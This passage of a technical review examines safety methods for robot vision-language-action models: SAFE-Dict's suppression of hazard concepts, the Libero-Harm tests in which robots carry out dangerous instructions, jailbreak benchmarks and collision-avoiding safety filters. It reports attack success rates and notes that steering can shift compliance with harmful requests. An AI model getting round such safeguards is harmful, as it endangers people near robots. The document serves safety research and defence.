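Besides its side effects on task success, steering can unintentionally change safety behaviour. A 2026 paper in the Findings of the ACL reported that steering language models toward a harmless trait raised or lowered their compliance with harmful requests by up to about 50 percentage points. Work from August 2026 reduces this side effect.

The VLA experiments described so far steered height, speed, the choice of object or task success, but none checked whether steering made the robot more willing to carry out hazardous instructions. The chatbot result may not transfer directly, because chatbots learn to refuse and most VLAs do not. The question matters most for a policy that has learned to decline, such as π0 after the extra training in HazardArena's physical trials. An engineer who later steers that policy to carry cups lower could weaken the training's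 effect without noticing, since ordinary tasks would still succeed. Running HazardArena's paired scenes with the steering on and off would show whether this happens.

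## Suppressing hazard concepts when an instruction is dangerous

Most VLAs never learned to refuse an instruction, so a robot told to put gasoline on a stove may do it. A failure monitor would raise no alarm, because the robot would be following the instruction successfully. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (Wen, Yang et al., 2026) presents a method called SAFE-Dict. It estimates how strongly the activations represent hazardous things such as gasoline or a knife, and weakens those representations when their total strength is too high.

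The method needs no retraining and no robot demonstrations. It relies mainly on a dictionary that assigns each concept one direction in the model's activations.

### From object names to directions

The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, images and instructions from the VLA's training data, and it listed the things that mattered for each task, such as "bowl", "gasoline container" or "lit stove". The main version of the dictionary has 128 concepts.

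The language model Qwen-3 then wrote instruction-like sentences about each concept, and the main experiments used 40 per concept. The sentences for gasoline include ones about refuelling a lawnmower, handing the container to a technician, and moving the can away from a heater. The VLA processed each sentence together with an image, and the researchers recorded the activation after the last layer.

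The direction for a concept is the first principal component of its activations, the line along which they extend furthest. This direction depends on whether the software subtracts the average first. Suppose three sentences about gasoline gave the activations (3, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 3), where the first number stands for gasoline and the second for how far the robot carries the can. With the average subtracted, only the second number varies, so the direction is (0, 1), which has nothing to do with gasoline. Without the subtraction, the direction is about (0.82, 0.57), which points mostly towards gasoline. Wen and colleagues' theoretical appendix does not subtract the average, which suits their purpose.

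To check the directions, the researchers found the ten recorded examples in which each concept was most active. None of these examples came from the data used to build the dictionary. Two of the researchers judged whether the examples involved the concept. On average 88% did, compared with 26% for random directions. These are good results for seven concepts, though the judges were among those who built the dictionary.

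Qwen-3 also gave each concept a harm weight between 0 and 1. The prompt included reference points such as 0.02 for a paper towel, 0.30 for a fork, 0.65 for scissors and 0.85 for a bottle of bleach.

### Scoring and editing an activation

While the robot is working, the software writes the current activation h as a mix of the dictionary's directions. It looks for coefficients z, one per concept, that minimise

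‖h − Dz‖² + 0.01 · Σ|zᵢ| + 0.0005 · Σzᵢ²

where the columns of D are the directions. The first term makes the mix resemble h. The second pushes small coefficients to zero, so that only a few concepts remain active, and the third keeps the solution stable when two directions are similar.

Measuring the activation along each concept direction separately would be simpler but could raise false alarms. Suppose the direction for "gasoline" is (1, 0), the direction for "can" is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The activation's dot product with the gasoline direction is 0.6, even though it matches the "can" direction exactly. Fitting the activation as a sparse mix of the two directions gives "can" a coefficient of about 1 and "gasoline" a coefficient of 0.

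The harm score is the sum of each harmful concept's weight times the size of its coefficient:

s = Σ wᵢ|zᵢ|

A negative coefficient counts as much as a positive one. This is probably because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

If the score s is above 0.85, the software picks the eight harmful concepts that contribute most to it and reduces their coefficients by 60%. For example, suppose the instruction is to put a gasoline can on the stove. Gasoline has a weight of 1.0 and a coefficient of 0.7, and the stove has a weight of 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.4. The score is 1.0 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.9, which is above the threshold, so the software reduces the coefficients to 0.28 and 0.16. These would give a score of 0.36.

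Finally, the software rebuilds the activation:

h′ = h − 0.6 · Σ zᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the direction of concept i, and the sum runs over the eight chosen concepts. This is the same edit as scaling a sparse-autoencoder feature by 0.4, except that the researchers named the concepts before looking for their directions, while an autoencoder's features start without names.

The formula leaves everything outside the dictionary unchanged. This matters because OpenVLA's activations have 4,096 numbers per token, and the dictionary's 128 directions can capture only part of them. In an earlier version of the method, keeping the remainder was optional. Discarding it would probably have made the policy's performance collapse, since OpenVLA lost about half its successes when Jin and colleagues replaced its last-layer activations with a copy far more accurate than 128 directions could give.

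With a single threshold, a small change in a coefficient can turn the edit on or off. In the example, a gasoline coefficient of 0.64 gives a score of 0.84, and nothing changes. A coefficient of 0.66 gives a score of 0.86, and the edit cuts the coefficient to about 0.26. If the score hovered near the threshold, the edit would switch on and off repeatedly. The SmolVLA project avoided this with a second, lower threshold.

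It is also unclear how the edit reached the arm in π0.5. An edit after the backbone's last layer could affect the arm only through the text subtask, but Wen and colleagues describe the method the same way for all models.

### Libero-Harm

Libero-Harm tests the method on LIBERO tasks whose instructions were changed as little as possible to make them dangerous. One tells the robot to turn on the stove and put a gasoline-filled jerry can on it, another to put a poisoned mug on a plate, and a third to put a metal mug in the microwave. Other hazards include sharp or unstable objects. In the table, "clean" tasks are those without the added hazard.

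| Policy | Attack success rate | Success on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, unsteered | 84.7% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA, SAFE-Dict | 7.8% | 75.8% |
| π0.5, unsteered | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| π0.5, SAFE-Dict | 9.1% | 76.9% |

A prompt with safety instructions reduced the attack success rate from 84.7% to 41.2%. SAFE-Dict reduced it much further, but the steered robots still carried out roughly one in twelve hazardous instructions.

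The unsteered policies completed the hazardous tasks slightly more often than the clean ones, so lack of skill can't explain much of the fall in attack success. Lack of skill was a problem with the raw rates in HazardArena. The method also rarely disturbs ordinary work with bowls and plates, since success on clean tasks fell by only two to three points.

In many of these tasks, however, the instruction names the hazard. A mug that the instruction calls poisoned looks like any other white mug, and a program that searched the text for "poisoned" or "gasoline" would also catch the danger. Reading activations should have an advantage when the hazard appears only in the image, as when a user says "put that can on the stove" and the can's label shows that it contains gasoline. Libero-Harm provides little evidence about such cases because it puts the danger in the instruction.

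The harm weights mattered less than one might expect. Wen and colleagues replaced them in several ways and kept everything else the same.

| Harm weights | Attack success, Libero-Harm | Task success, IS-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Set by the language model | 7.8% | 59.2% |
| Same weight for every harmful concept | 9.6% | 57.8% |
| Shuffled among the harmful concepts | 13.1% | 54.9% |
| Weight 1 for every concept, harmless ones included | 8.4% | 52.1% |

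In the last row, a bowl has the same weight as gasoline, yet the attack success rate is almost as low as with the original weights. A method can therefore score well on Libero-Harm without distinguishing hazardous objects from harmless ones. The damage from suppressing everything shows up only in task success, measured here on IS-Bench, a separate benchmark of household tasks.

### What the arm does after the edit

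Wen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the robot carries out the hazardous behaviour, so every other outcome counts in favour of the defence. A robot that leaves the gasoline can where it is scores the same as one that drops the can next to a lit burner. HazardArena's commit rate, which records how often the robot reaches the point just before harm occurs, would distinguish these two cases.

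The edit is meant to weaken hazardous concepts without halting the task, but the paper does not describe what the arm does once the edit is active. The success rate on clean tasks doesn't show this either, because the edit presumably rarely triggers when no hazard is present.

Weakening "gasoline" probably stops the robot by disrupting the task, for example because the model can no longer identify which object to pick up. OpenVLA has no learned refusals that the edit could bring out. If the edit only removed the information that the can holds gasoline, the robot would treat it as an ordinary can and put it on the stove, but the low attack success rate shows that this was not the usual outcome. OpenVLA often stood still when other researchers damaged its activations, and something similar may have happened here.

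Disruption can still prevent harm, but how well it does so depends on when it happens. An arm that stops before the grasp is safe. In the jerry-can task, however, the instruction begins with turning on the stove, so an arm that stops after doing that and picking up the can is holding gasoline near a flame. Refusal training, as in the HazardArena experiments, trains the model to return the arm to its starting position instead, whereas SAFE-Dict provides no such alternative action.

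### Moving the gasoline away from a heater

If the edit works by disruption, it should also interfere with safe uses of dangerous objects. For example, "put the gasoline can on the heater" and "move the gasoline can away from the heater" involve the same two objects. If gasoline has a weight of 1.0 and a coefficient of 0.7, and the heater has a weight of 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.4, both instructions score 0.9 and get the same edit. If that edit stops the arm during the second instruction, the can stays next to the heater. The attack success rate doesn't count this failure because the instruction was not an attack.

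The activations for the two instructions must differ, since the unsteered robot moves in different directions. But the dictionary contains only objects, materials and states, with no entry for "towards" or "away from". The difference is therefore mostly in the part of the activation that the score doesn't measure and the edit doesn't change.

The gasoline direction comes from sentences about harmless uses, including the one about moving the can away from a heater, so it represents gasoline in general. Wen and colleagues justify the method by arguing that only a few concepts are unsafe for a robot, but their examples are acts, such as handing a knife to a child. The dictionary breaks this act into "knife" and "child", the same two entries involved when a robot takes a knife away from a child.

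In one test, the list of harmful concepts includes "child", so a child in the scene would raise the harm score. That is reasonable as a warning, but if the trigger fires, the edit may weaken the network's representation of the child, which the robot would need most to act safely.

The theoretical guarantee has the same gap. The paper's appendix gives a bound on how well the method generalises to new instructions. The bound assumes concept sufficiency, meaning that some function g of the concept activations c always gives the right safety decision. If moving the can towards the heater and moving it away produce the same c, g(c) would have to be both "unsafe" and "safe". No function can do this, so the bound doesn't cover these cases.

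One experiment in the appendices comes close to testing harmless uses. The researchers weakened one concept at a time, both on tasks where it was the source of danger and on similar harmless tasks.

| Concept weakened | Fall in success on harmless tasks (points) | Fall in hazardous behaviour (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | 1.7 | 63.5 |
| Bleach bottle | 1.3 | 58.9 |
| Knife | 1.4 | 56.8 |
| Scissors | 1.0 | 49.7 |

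The small effect of weakening "knife" on harmless tasks does not settle the objection, because those tasks include both ones where the object is absent and ones where it is present but not dangerous. The experiment includes no separate figure for the second kind. If one harmless task in ten involved using a knife safely and all the damage fell on those tasks, the overall loss of 1.4 points would mean a loss of 14 points on them.

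An experimenter could get the missing number from HazardArena, where Chen and colleagues deliberately label no object as safe or unsafe in itself. In some of their scene pairs, such as the one with the power bank, both scenes contain the same object.

### A planner in a simulated household

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains many cases in which the safe action involves the hazardous object. The benchmark puts a vision-language model in charge of a simulated household robot. The model looks at images from five cameras and chooses the next step from 18 ready-made skills, such as opening a cabinet or placing something on a surface. It doesn't control the motors, so the benchmark tests planning, not the movements of a VLA.

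The benchmark has 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks. About a quarter of the risks require a precaution before a risky step, such as wiping a dirty plate before putting an apple on it. The others require an action afterwards, such as turning off the stove. In one scenario, the robot should remove a bottle of oil from the stove before lighting the burner. Weakening the concepts "oil" and "stove" at that moment would seem to make this precaution harder.

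Wen and colleagues report that SAFE-Dict lowered task success from 66.5% to 59.2% and raised safe success from 27.3% to 72.5%. The safe success rate can never be higher than the task success rate, so 59.2% and 72.5% cannot both be right. If the second result were sound, it would be strong evidence against the objection about harmless uses.

Wen and colleagues' results for a safety prompt have the same problem, and here the cause is visible. They print the numbers from Lu and colleagues' paper one place too early. The original row for the same model lists a task success rate of 49.1%, a safe success rate of 29.8% and then four other measures.

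| Qwen2.5-VL on IS-Bench | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 66.5% | 27.3% |
| Safety prompt, as Wen and colleagues print it | 29.8% | 67.9% |
| Safety prompt, as Lu and colleagues print it | 49.1% | 29.8% |
| SAFE-Dict, as Wen and colleagues print it | 59.2% | 72.5% |

The SAFE-Dict column may have shifted in the same way. If so, 59.2% would be the safe success rate, and 72.5% would be safety recall, the share of triggered safety conditions that the robot met. This is a guess, because Wen and colleagues label these two numbers "task success" and "safe success" throughout their other experiments. However, in one appendix test, task success with SAFE-Dict is about 75%, higher than for the unmodified model.

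On either reading, safe success was at most 59.2%. Even that would be surprisingly high, because the same model reached only 45.3% when Lu and colleagues gave it a prompt listing the exact safety conditions for each task. It would be odd if weakening the model's representation of hazards helped more than telling it exactly what to watch for. The other models generally improved with the list too, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is noticing the risk.

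The corrected figures also change the comparison with the safety prompt. In these figures, the prompt lowered task success by 17 points, about half the drop that Wen and colleagues report, and barely changed safe success.

### Detecting danger instead of objects

A better trigger would respond to what is about to happen. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) offers some evidence on whether a VLA's activations contain that information. The researchers showed three VLAs about 1,500 videos in which a hazard develops into visible harm, always with the instruction "complete the household task". They measured how unusual the changes in the activations were at each moment, compared with calm parts of the videos.

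In the vision and language parts of the networks, the measure rose as the harm approached and peaked when it began. The parts that generate actions responded less. Controlling for object motion and changes in appearance cut the difference to about a third, so much of the signal came from ordinary changes in the picture. The remainder suggests that the networks encode some information about the danger, but that little of it affects the movements. The policies were only given videos, so the experiment can't show whether a trigger based on this signal would fire before the robot itself caused harm.

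Another option is to ask a vision-language model whether the instruction is safe in the current scene. It can in principle distinguish moving gasoline towards a heater from moving it away, since it receives the whole sentence. But its judgement can depend on superficial cues. *SAVeS* (2026) reports that the judgement of the same scene can switch between "safe" and "unsafe" when someone draws a marker on the image, adds a phrase that directs attention to one part of it, or asks the model to reason about safety first. Such errors would block harmless tasks or let hazardous ones through.

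### Hazards outside the dictionary

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed dictionary limits their method. It covers only anticipated dangers, and they expect it to miss new hazards and rare cases. For example, if a robot were told to put a lithium battery in the oven and the dictionary had no entry for batteries, the fit would leave most of the battery's representation in the remainder, which the edit preserves. The harm score might also never reach the threshold.

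When the dictionary was built for one benchmark and tested on another, the attack success rate fell from 73.4% to 27.6%, compared with 10.9% when the dictionary matched the benchmark. A mismatched dictionary still blocked most attacks, but it let through about two and a half times as many as a matched one. The model was Qwen2.5-VL, not a VLA, so the gap could differ on a robot arm.

A larger dictionary helped only up to a point. On the BadRobot benchmark, 10.8% of attacks still succeeded with 32 concepts, 6.0% with 128 and 5.7% with 256, while task success on IS-Bench fell from 62.8% to 58.3% over the same range. These benchmarks contain known kinds of hazard, so adding concepts soon stops helping much. The extra concepts might matter more in a real home.

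The BadRobot and RoboPAIR benchmarks test models against jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get around a model's safeguards. On BadRobot, SAFE-Dict reduced the attack success rate from 73.8% to 6.3% for one vision-language model and from 29.5% to 5.4% for another. On RoboPAIR, the rate fell from 50.3% to 19.5%. The best competing defence came within about one percentage point of SAFE-Dict on RoboPAIR and about two for the second model on BadRobot. These tests did not involve VLAs either, so the evidence about robot arms comes almost entirely from Libero-Harm, which the same group built and ran in simulation.

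The researchers chose the threshold and the strength of the edit by comparing results on the jailbreak benchmarks and IS-Bench, so the reported scores on those benchmarks are probably somewhat optimistic.

Their other stated limits concern dangers that don't come from the instruction. SAFE-Dict doesn't correct perception errors, so if a robot mistakes a bottle of bleach for a bottle of water, SAFE-Dict may assign a low harm score and let the robot pour the bleach into a glass. It also doesn't deal with unstable motion or unexpected contact. For example, a robot following a harmless instruction to carry soup to a table could knock over a candle. Wen and colleagues leave such cases to safeguards elsewhere in the system.

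## Safety filters that correct the robot's commands

The usual safeguard against an accident like the knocked-over candle is a safety filter, which checks each command the policy produces and changes it if the arm would hit something. The filter leaves the network's weights and activations unchanged, so it can protect a robot even if its VLA is a closed product.

### Braking near an obstacle

Most filters for VLAs use a control barrier function. An engineer chooses a quantity b that measures how far the robot is from danger, such as the distance from the gripper to a safety margin around a vase. It is positive outside the margin, zero at the edge and negative inside. The filter allows only commands for which

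db/dt ≥ −γb

Here db/dt is how fast b changes if the arm carries out the command, and γ is a positive constant. The quantity b is a control barrier function if a safe robot always has at least one command that meets this condition.

Suppose the gripper is 0.10 m from the margin and γ is 2 per second. Then db/dt must be at least −0.2 m/s, so the gripper may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s. If the VLA commands 0.35 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.2 m/s. At 20 commands a second, the gripper moves 0.01 m during that step, and the next limit is 0.18 m/s. After one second of moving at the limit, the gripper is 0.012 m from the margin and may approach at only 0.024 m/s, so it gets closer without crossing. If something pushes it 0.02 m inside the margin, b is −0.02 m and the condition requires it to back out at 0.04 m/s or faster.

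Many commands may meet the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the VLA's own command:

minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to db/dt ≥ −γb

where u is the velocity sent to the arm. If the vase stands still and the gripper doesn't rotate, db/dt is n·u, where n is the direction that leads straight away from the vase. When the VLA's command breaks the condition, the solution is

u = u_VLA + (−γb − n·u_VLA)·n

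The filter makes the smallest correction needed to the commanded velocity, as Buurmeijer and colleagues do to activations. For example, if the VLA commands 0.35 m/s towards the vase and 0.10 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the vase to 0.20 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The sideways motion often carries the arm past the obstacle. If the VLA heads straight for the vase, there is no sideways motion and the arm may stall.

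### AEGIS

Hu and colleagues presented AEGIS in December 2025 as the first system to apply control barrier functions to a VLA. At the start of a rollout, a vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the object most likely to get in the way. A detector locates that object, and two depth cameras supply points on its surface. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid around those points and represents the gripper as another. The barrier b is the distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a flat plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. The software tilts the plane as the gripper moves to avoid braking the gripper more than necessary.

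AEGIS uses γ = 10 per second, so it brakes late. The gripper in the example could keep moving at 0.35 m/s until it was 3.5 cm from the obstacle.

On SafeLIBERO, the version of LIBERO with added obstacles, obstacle avoidance rose from 18.69% to 77.85% and task success from 50.88% to 68.13%. The abstract gives these improvements as 59.16% and 17.25%, which are percentage points. Task success rose because collisions often ruin the task, for example when a toppled carton lands on the object the robot should pick up.

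In those tests, the researchers locked the gripper's orientation, and they suggest that allowing rotation could raise task success considerably without improving avoidance much. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an independent test of the public AEGIS code with a different vision-language model. Avoidance rose from 16.6% to 69.3% and task success from 60.0% to 64.9%, a slightly smaller gain in avoidance and a much smaller one in task success than in the original tests. Safe success rose from 15.1% to 49.8%. AEGIS prevented most collisions, but about half of the rollouts still ended in a collision or an unfinished task.

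### What the guarantee assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, assuming that the vision-language model identifies the right object and that both ellipsoids completely enclose the real shapes. However, their software discards the 20% of surface points furthest from the centre to remove stray measurements. If some of those points belong to the handle of a mug, the ellipsoid may not enclose the handle.

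AEGIS also relies on the gripper's velocity being exactly 0.2 times the command. Its proof treats the control as continuous, whereas real software holds each command until the next one. With γ = 10 and a gap of 2 cm, for example, the filter lets the gripper approach at 0.2 m/s. If the next check comes 50 milliseconds later, the gripper has moved 1 cm and is still outside the boundary, but after 150 milliseconds it would have moved 3 cm and be 1 cm inside. The proof also covers only the gripper and only stationary obstacles.

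Finally, someone has to be able to express the danger geometrically. This is easy for a vase, because the distance to it is easy to compute, but whether something is poisoned can't be expressed as a distance.

In the rollouts that Hu and colleagues plot, b never falls below zero, so the estimated ellipsoids stayed apart, much as Buurmeijer and colleagues' corrected readings stay inside their limits. The real objects could still collide, and the robot had collisions in about 22% of all rollouts. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions to perception errors and to contact by parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover.

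Agarwal tested both explanations. Covering the wrist and forearm as well, with five ellipsoids in all, lowered the collision rate on SafeLIBERO from 31.3% to 25.2%. In a test where the obstacle moved 30 cm during the rollout, the full system had collisions in 22.4% of rollouts. Using the obstacle's exact shape and path from the simulator lowered this only to 18.4%, so better perception would remove only a small part of the remaining collisions in that test. The elbow and upper arm still had no protection, and the filter only approximates how the forearm moves when the gripper follows a command.

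Sometimes no command meets all of a filter's conditions, for example when the gripper is between two obstacles that are both too close. Agarwal's software then carries out the VLA's original command and records the event. An emergency stop would be safer in most kitchens, although a stopped arm can be dangerous if it is holding a pan over someone's hand.

### Corrections that break the task

A filter changes where the arm goes, but the VLA still chooses the next movement. Hu and colleagues saw the arm avoid an obstacle and then fail the task, because the detour had taken it to a height or sideways position that was rare in the VLA's training data. Steering can cause a similar problem inside the model, by changing the activations so much that the later layers receive inputs unlike those they received in training.

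In Agarwal's experiments, π0.5 avoided the obstacle but failed the task in 1.5% of rollouts without a filter and in 21.9% with a five-ellipsoid filter. In many of the rollouts where the filter prevented a collision, the robot still failed the task.

In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that filtering interfered more with task completion on three other simulated tasks. They used the filter from AEGIS, tuned it for each task and gave it the obstacles' true positions. Averaged over six settings with still or moving obstacles, collisions fell from 74% to 29%, but collision-free success rose only from 6% to 24%. In 48% of rollouts with the filter, the arm hit nothing but didn't finish the task. Small corrections near the object often spoiled the grasp. Some arms also failed before they reached the moving obstacle, so the drop in collisions overstates the filter's benefit.

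Zou and colleagues' alternative is a small separate network, trained by reinforcement learning, that receives the VLA's planned path and the obstacle positions and chooses the actual movement. It may wait for an obstacle to pass or leave the path and rejoin it. The collision-free success rate was 53%, and 21% of rollouts had collisions. But training took about 82 million simulated steps, and there is no proof that the network is safe. Zou and colleagues also built and tuned the filter that their method beat.

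SafeVLA trains the VLA itself for safety through reinforcement learning with safety constraints, but this requires retraining the model.

### Reading attention to find the target

A robot has to touch the object it is supposed to pick up, so a filter must distinguish that object from obstacles. AEGIS makes this distinction once, at the start. A filter that Park and colleagues published in June 2026 makes it at every control step by reading the VLA's internal attention, without changing any activations.

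In π0.5, a few attention heads, the parallel units that do a layer's attention, focus mostly on the object that the arm is approaching. The researchers recorded every head during four rollouts and chose the best one, head 3 of layer 12. A separate image model outlines each movable object, and the software adds up the head's attention within each outline over the most recent steps. It then divides the total by the outline's area so that large objects don't score higher just because they cover more of the picture. The filter treats the object with the highest score as the target and all others as obstacles. If the top two scores are close, it treats every object as an obstacle.

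The baseline, which the abstract calls an oracle, received the obstacle's true position from the simulator, but only at the start. The table shows averages over the four SafeLIBERO suites, calculated from the results for each suite.

| Method | Collisions, still obstacle | Safe success, still obstacle | Collisions, moving obstacle | Safe success, moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
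| Position fixed at the start | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| Attention-guided filter | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

The 43% advantage in the abstract is the difference, in percentage points, between collision rates of 71% and 27% with moving obstacles. With still obstacles, the attention-guided filter did slightly worse overall and much worse on the Long suite, where the target changes during the task.

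Attention may not explain most of the gap. The new filter also locates every obstacle again at each step, while the baseline keeps an outdated position, and any filter that tracked the obstacles would have this advantage. Park and colleagues did not test tracking without attention. Agarwal's filter follows the obstacle by tracking points in the camera image, without access to the VLA's activations. Averaged over six kinds of test, five with a moving obstacle, it reduced collisions from 65.6% to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 rollouts with this filter and in 11 of 16 without it.

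A steering method could also use the attention signal as a trigger. Over 80 Long rollouts, attention on the target early in the rollout separated later successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.89.

Park and colleagues treat their barrier as a practical safety margin and do not claim a formal guarantee, because the barrier simplifies the condition that proves two ellipsoids are apart.

### Correcting a movement while the network generates it

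AEGIS checks one command at a time, so the arm may not begin to turn until it is close to the obstacle. A VLA that outputs action chunks has already planned further ahead, so Cui and colleagues filter a whole chunk at once. They show a physical arm going around a bottle and finishing its task.

The method in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, from July 2026, goes a step further and corrects the chunk during flow matching. After each of the ten flow steps, the software adds up the unfinished actions to predict where the gripper would be after every action. It computes a barrier value B for each predicted position and requires

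B(next position) ≥ (1 − γ) · B(current position)

This is the earlier condition for movement in steps. If any pair of positions breaks it, the software finds the smallest change to the chunk that makes every pair meet it and applies that change. The next flow step continues from the corrected chunk, so the network can adapt the rest of the movement to the correction. Each calculation takes less than a millisecond.

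Planning ahead allows gentler corrections. If the gripper has to move 5 cm to the left to avoid an obstacle, a filter that plans ten steps ahead can shift it by 0.5 cm per step. A filter that reacts two steps before the collision has to shift it by 2.5 cm per step.

On SafeLIBERO, the method avoided collisions in 82.8% of rollouts and completed the task in 81.6%. These rates are 5.0 and 13.5 percentage points higher than those of AEGIS, or 6.3% and 19.8% higher in the relative terms the paper uses. Success on the Long suite rose from 43.8% to 76.8%.

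The new method had two advantages in this comparison. It read the obstacles' positions from the simulator, whereas AEGIS had to estimate them from cameras. It also seems to have had a longer time limit. In one Object scenario, π0.5 never succeeded and took exactly 300 steps on average, which must have been its limit, but the new method averaged 484 steps in another Object scenario. The figures for AEGIS match those in its developers' own paper, so the researchers probably did not run it again under the longer limit. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting the movement during generation.

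Correcting the chunk early also means that this method, like steering, can't act in the middle of a chunk the way an ordinary filter can.

### Filters and steering compared

Filters are best suited to limits on motion. To keep the gripper below 30 cm, an engineer can set b to 30 cm minus the current height. At 28 cm and γ = 2 per second, the gripper may rise at no more than 4 cm/s. The filter gets the height from the joint sensors, so it doesn't need an observer to estimate it from the activations. A speed limit is even simpler because the software only has to scale down commands that are too fast. Steering can also change height and speed, but the longest test of a limit enforced by steering lasted 25 control steps.

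Whether a barrier works for a forbidden object depends on whether the policy is reaching for it. A barrier around a vase protects it while the arm reaches for something else. If the policy is reaching for the fork when only the banana is acceptable, a barrier around the fork will probably leave the arm stuck in front of it. Steering could in principle redirect the arm to the banana. The attention-guided filter would fail here because it would identify the fork as the target and remove its protection. Barriers are also too coarse for the mug of coffee, which the robot may hold by the handle but not by the rim, unless someone models the parts of the mug separately.

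A collision filter does not stop a robot from carrying out a hazardous instruction if the motion involves no collision. For example, the robot may carry a gasoline can to the stove without touching anything on the way. None of the filters above addresses hazardous instructions, but SAFE-Dict blocked most of them in simulation.

A safety filter could handle dangers that depend on what the objects are if someone expressed them as distance rules, such as "keep gasoline at least half a metre from a heater". *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models for Semantically Safe Dual-Robot Control via Control Barrier Functions* (Gu, Cheng and Gao, 2026) enforces semantic rules this way, alongside ordinary collision limits, on two-armed robots. A distance rule would also handle the instruction to move the gasoline can away from the heater, which SAFE-Dict may get wrong. Moving the can away increases the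 barrier function b, so the filter's condition always allows it, while moving the can closer makes the arm slow down and stop. But people have to think of each rule in advance, and the system still has to recognise the can and the heater.

An engineer can check the assumptions behind a filter's guarantee because they concern physical quantities. Agarwal, for example, measured a median error of 2.1 cm in the estimated centre of still obstacles, and an engineer could widen the filter's margin to allow for it. The guarantee for steering covers only a reading inside the network, and nobody has a model of the later layers as precise as the equations for an arm's joints.

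A filter needs the arm's geometry, calibrated cameras (usually with depth) and a description of the obstacles. It doesn't need access to the VLA's weights or activations unless it reads the model's attention or edits its flow steps. Steering needs that access, plus labelled recordings or a list of concepts for each model, but it doesn't need a map of the scene.

Neither approach has to be slow, as these measurements from different computers show.

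| Method | Added computing time |
|---|---|
| AEGIS | 0.36 ms per control step |
| Filter with five ellipsoids and tracking | 2.0 ms per control step, plus 3.1 ms at every fifth step |
| Attention-guided filter | 49.3 ms per control step |
| Observers with the smallest correction, π0.5 | about 1% per policy run |
| CTRL-STEER's learned controller, OpenVLA | about 22 ms per control step |

The filters that identify an obstacle at the start also need about 1.6 seconds on Agarwal's laptop before the robot moves. The attention-guided filter takes 49.3 milliseconds, mostly to find the objects, and reading the attention adds only 0.8 milliseconds to each run of the policy. At 20 commands a second, a control step lasts 50 milliseconds, so this filter keeps up only if the policy computes its next chunk in parallel.

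No study discussed here compares a filter with steering on the same tasks. The filter papers compare their methods with unfiltered policies, other filters and retrained policies, while the steering experiments mostly use unsteered policies, changed instructions and other steering methods as baselines. The collision rates above therefore can't be compared with the steering results, most of which don't include collision counts. A direct test would be fairly easy, since π0.5 is common in both fields and SafeLIBERO is public. Researchers could run π0.5 with steering, with a filter and with both from the same 1,600 starting states and count safe successes.
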